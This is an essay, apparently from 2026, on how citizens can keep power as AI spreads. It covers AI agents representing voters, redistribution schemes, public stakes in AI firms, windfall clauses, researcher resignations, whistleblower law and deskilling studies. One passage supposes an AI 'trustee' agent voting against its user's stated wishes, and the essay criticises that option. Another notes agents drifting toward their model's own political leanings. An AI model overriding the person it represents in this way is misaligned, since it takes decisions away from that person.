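People could also use AI to gain influence. Few people have time to read every draft law that affects them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents could take part in public consultations for their users, or just alert them when something important to them comes up. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform, already open to the public, where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

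*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that an agent has to know what its user wants before it can represent her. Even small errors can change the result of a vote if they all favour the same side. Suppose 52% of citizens oppose a law and 48% support it. If 5% of the opponents' agents wrongly voted in favour, the law would pass with 50.6%. If 5% of the agents on each side made mistakes, the errors would mostly cancel out and the law would still fail.

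Agents built on the same model may well err in the same direction. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites research by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with different assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of interacting agents can develop biases that none of them shows alone, so testing each agent separately would not reveal these biases.

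It is also unclear how much an AI agent should decide for itself. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies a distinction from political theory between a delegate, who does what the voters would do, and a trustee, who follows their own judgement. If a citizen opposes a fuel tax, a delegate would vote against it, while a trustee might vote for it, expecting the tax to benefit her in the long run. Even if the trustee was right, she would have handed another decision to AI. A delegate that told her the arguments and let her change her instructions would leave her with more influence.

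Competition would help AI representatives spread. They are cheap, and a citizen gains by using one whether or not anyone else does, so no treaty is necessary. But people who could afford better agents would gain more, so governments have a reason to provide good ones to everybody. Officials would also need a legal duty to consider what the agents submit. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work can easily ignore even millions of well-argued submissions, and AI representatives can't put pressure on it by going on strike.

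### Income is not the same as power

If AI does most of the work, people will need income from something other than wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the main proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect that if AI could do every essential task, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Ownership is far less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stock.

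A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. No country has introduced one permanently. A fixed payment would soon matter little in a fast-growing economy. If it started at a fifth of average income, it would be worth only a twentieth once average income had quadrupled. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to income from capital and paying for it with taxes on capital.

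Another option is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a right to a share of the income from capital. These payments would grow automatically as the amount of capital grew. People would have to be barred from selling their shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

The two schemes could produce the same incomes but distribute power differently. Growiec and colleagues note that even if a tax took nearly all the income from capital and shared it equally, a small group would still own the capital. Those owners would have reason to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits. People who lived on the payments could vote against this but could not threaten to stop working.

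Income still brings some power. People with a secure income can choose what to buy and have time to campaign or stand for office. But this power depends on whoever pays them, as in the earlier example of a government that gives everyone an allowance.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 is meant to give the public both income and control. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies and put the shares in a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). If the fund held $7 trillion, a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the United States a little over $1,000 a year.

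A commission of seven people would control the fund's voting shares and use them to block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would therefore get the dividend directly but influence the companies only through elected politicians. Owning half the stock might not give the fund half the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so half of the remaining votes would come to about 25% unless the law also changed the voting rules.

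OpenAI has discussed a smaller version with the Trump administration, in which all leading American developers would give 5% of their shares to a common fund. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's contribution would be worth more than $40 billion. A 5% dividend on that amount would pay each American about $6 a year. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage in July and noted that the arrangement would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

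This conflict of interest would be larger under the Sanders bill. If a safety delay cut AI companies' dividends by a fifth, every American would lose about $200 that year, and politicians who supported the delay would have to defend the loss. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, similarly objects that public ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. Public ownership could therefore spread the gains from AI while making it harder to slow AI down.

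Even so, the idea is popular. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

### Promising to share extreme profits

Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away much of any extreme profits they make from AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes a definition of such profits as "a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output". A company pays nothing when it makes the promise and may never have to pay.

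Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the clause could also make a race safer. They added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing to a rival. In the extended model, the winner gives a share τ (tau) of the prize to good causes. A second number, d, measures how much companies dislike these donations. If d is 0, a company values the donated money as much as its own profits, and if d is 1, it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces enmity from e to

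e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

because a company that loses the race now misses out on less.

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2, the enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. If companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 28%. Both companies gain from the pledge, as the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 and the rival's from 0.20 to about 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would make the leader completely safe.

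Companies are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety. Suppose two companies do not yet know who is ahead, enmity is 0.5 and skill matters as much as in the earlier table. Bova and colleagues find that both would do better pledging the entire prize than having no clause, as long as d is at most about 0.4. A company that later found itself in the lead would want a smaller pledge, but would often still prefer the original clause to none.

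In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single foreign developer could prevent it. The winner also has to keep its promise, though by then it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Tan's race model also favours sharing the prize. Tan treats the clause as a treaty between states, but a state that won would have the same temptation to break its promise.

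The clause also does little to help people keep power. Companies are more willing to sign if they like the causes that will receive the money, and the easiest way to ensure this is to let them choose. The public would then benefit from the winning company's donations but have no say in where they went.

### What a country can do alone

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Taxes on capital have a similar problem, because investors can move their money abroad. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Garman to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. A company would then owe France the same amount whether its head office was in Paris or Dubai, and could avoid paying only by giving up its French customers.

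A tax on sales could also help countries that have no leading AI company. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one where a company pays tax also have a claim on its profits, since the company may depend on workers, data and natural resources from many of them. But a small country would have less bargaining power, because a company would lose less by leaving its market.

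*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models and argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Growiec and colleagues expect this tax to become irrelevant in the long run, as income shifts from AI software to the chips and robots it runs on. But the argument for acting early applies to most of these remedies, because a general strike can still force a government to negotiate.

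A later government could repeal an early law once its citizens had lost that leverage, and payments alone give people no way to prevent this. Judges and police officers who can refuse to enforce unlawful orders would make repeal harder as long as the state still needed them.

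## What individuals can do

Researchers at frontier developers have some of the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their employers can't yet build the next model without them. That control may not last, since Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research. Other people can sue, vote and decide how much to hand over to AI in their own lives.

### A joint request from rival companies' staff

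In July 2026, employees of competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down in case they needed it. As Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

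When the letter came out, 1,134 people had signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it officially. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

A researcher who asks her own company to slow down is asking it to fall behind its rivals. The letter avoids this problem because the tools would apply to every developer. It also protects the people who sign, since a company can hardly punish an employee for signing a statement that its chief scientist also signed.

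John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That would help in a stag hunt, where a public statement by a rival's senior staff gives a company some reason to trust the rival to pause.

But the signatories promised nothing about their own work. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This didn't contradict the letter. The letter may still have helped prompt the pacing rules that Amodei proposed that autumn.

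### Why some researchers resigned

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September. In his resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get to superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take unless it was extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.

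According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon after writing the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

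Robinson considered staying to fight for these changes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety must come from outside. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

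On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He says it lacks time and people.

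### The case for staying

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the dilemma of many safety researchers he knows. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

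Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed there even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he believes the company is trying its best but says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Employees can also argue against a release before it happens. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models, or even to train new ones. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay six days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the debate influenced that decision.

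### What a resignation changes

The direct effect of leaving a job in capabilities research depends on how much more the researcher would have contributed than her replacement. If she would shorten a year-long project by ten days and her replacement would shorten it by nine, her resignation delays the project by one day, which barely slows the race. No longer contributing to something she thinks is wrong may still be reason enough to leave.

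By the same reasoning, a safety researcher's departure does less harm if the company replaces her. If she would find ten serious flaws a year and her replacement would find eight, the company misses two. She might find five at an independent organisation, for a net gain of three. But if her post stays empty for half the year, her replacement finds only four, and the company misses six, one more than she finds elsewhere.

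Bengio's appeal would do more to slow a company if many capabilities researchers answered it together. A company with 20 equally good applicants waiting can replace 20 people who leave, but if 50 leave, 30 gaps remain.

Resignations could also leave the company with less careful staff. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety, 200 of them resign, and only one in ten of their replacements is worried. The worried share falls from 30% to 12%, and anyone who argues against a risky release has fewer allies. Bengio is addressing people who prioritise safety, so this is the main danger in his advice.

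The largest visible effect of Coxon's resignation came from what he said afterwards. His post received more than 115 million views, and he was a credible witness because he gave up money to speak, leaving two months before any of his equity vested. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in attention that grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. It is unclear how much Coxon influenced those executives.

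Similar resignations had happened before, but Nolan thought it was new for Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, to publicly confirm parts of Coxon's account. They could speak about the company's current thinking because they still worked there. A warning from someone who resigns may therefore carry more weight if some colleagues who agree with it stay at the company.

Some people find a position between the two. Benton left Anthropic for METR because he doubts that politicians will restrain companies while the public can't see what happens inside them. METR's staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic. There are few such jobs, so this can't be general advice.

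### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's control. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke the law, so the protection can cover dangers that arise from racing between developers, which is legal.

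The act has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That might have included Robinson, but probably not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. And it protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, so it doesn't cover a magazine essay or a social media post.

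Other laws fill some of these gaps. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report fraud against shareholders. It could cover a report that a company had misled investors about a danger, but not a report of the danger itself. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive can protect someone who goes public about a breach of EU law if the breach presents an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

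Whether people can criticise a former employer in public may depend on their contracts. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of leading developers, reports that a company may let departing staff keep vested equity only if they promise not to disparage it. This gives the company more leverage over people with more equity, so senior employees, who know most, have the most to lose by speaking.

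### Lawsuits and local votes

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

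A court order against all five companies, like a law, would restrain them all at once, without the companies having to make an agreement that might break competition law. Developers in China, and any American company outside the case, could continue developing AI.

The nonprofits face a difficult legal argument. California's main statute of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a court stop an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff must already have lost money or property because of it, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, that an organisation can count resources it diverted to counter a practice as such a loss, which may help. Even a failed suit could make internal documents public. It could also discourage executives from voicing their fears, since the plaintiffs are using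 candid warnings as evidence.

Voters have had quicker results opposing data centres. On 3 November, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

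Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so it would be a mistake to count their opposition as a vote against losing control to AI. A company that built its own clean power supply and recycled its water might satisfy many of them without slowing its AI training.

A town that refuses a data centre can't stop the company from building it in the next county. Refusals slow AI development only if they become common enough to make sites scarce or expensive, but companies would then have a reason to build abroad, where American inspectors may have no access. Local votes against data centres do show politicians that opposing the industry can be popular. This could help pass a national law limiting the pace of AI development, even though the voters had other reasons for opposing the data centres.

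### Keeping skills in use

People can also limit how much they depend on AI. The study of doctors who became worse at detecting tumours compared their work before and after AI was introduced, so something else might have caused the decline. Randomised experiments provide better evidence.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam where no one could use it. A third group used a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

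In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to score higher than those who had the assistant write the code, though the people who asked may have been more interested in learning.

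Both experiments measured how well people learned something new over a short period. They don't show how fast an expert loses an old skill, or whether people who rely on AI lose influence over their lives. They do suggest that how people use AI matters, and that it is better to attempt a problem before asking it for the answer.

It also makes sense to let an AI agent work out how to do something before letting it decide what to do. Someone who lets an agent find the cheapest train can easily check the result and do the job herself next time. If she lets it decide which friends to visit, she may gradually lose track of what she would have chosen. Before handing over a regular decision, she could ask whether she would notice if the agent made it badly.

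Employees who practise working without AI get less done. If AI doubles what an employee produces, working without it one day in five cuts her output by 10%, and a colleague who never practises may get the promotion. Employers have some reason to pay for practice because they need people who can check AI's work, but each would prefer to hire people another firm has trained. Individual habits therefore need support from professional bodies or employers to survive at work, though they face much less pressure in private life.

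### Enhancing people to keep up

A more radical proposal is to make people more capable. Elon Musk argued at a 2019 event for his brain-implant company, Neuralink, that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection between brain and computer would let them choose to merge with it. If enhanced people could do some work at least as well as AI, economies and governments would still need them.

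A faster connection between brains and computers may not be enough for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, whether someone is typing, talking or playing a video game. They expect a brain implant to run into the same limit because thinking is the slow part. Enhancement would therefore have to change how people think, and keep changing it as AI improved. Each person would need another operation for every upgrade, while a company can copy a better AI system onto thousands of machines in a day.

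Human enhancement could also extend competitive pressure to people's bodies and minds. Suppose two people compete for a job worth 100, and each has an even chance of getting it. An implant costs 20, including the medical risk, and raises one person's chance to 80% if the other doesn't have one.

| Choices | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Neither has the implant | 50 each |
| Only one has it | 60 with the implant, 20 without |
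| Both have it | 30 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both people get the implant and end up worse off. Calling the operation voluntary doesn't help someone who can't find work without it. Armies and countries could face the same pressure.

The objection is weaker for enhancements that are good in themselves. If the implant also prevented dementia, and each person valued that at 30, both would be better off having it even though neither gained an advantage over the other. But someone whose memory or concentration depends on an implant also depends on the company that maintains it. If the company can change the software or withdraw support, she has kept her job by giving the company power over how she thinks.
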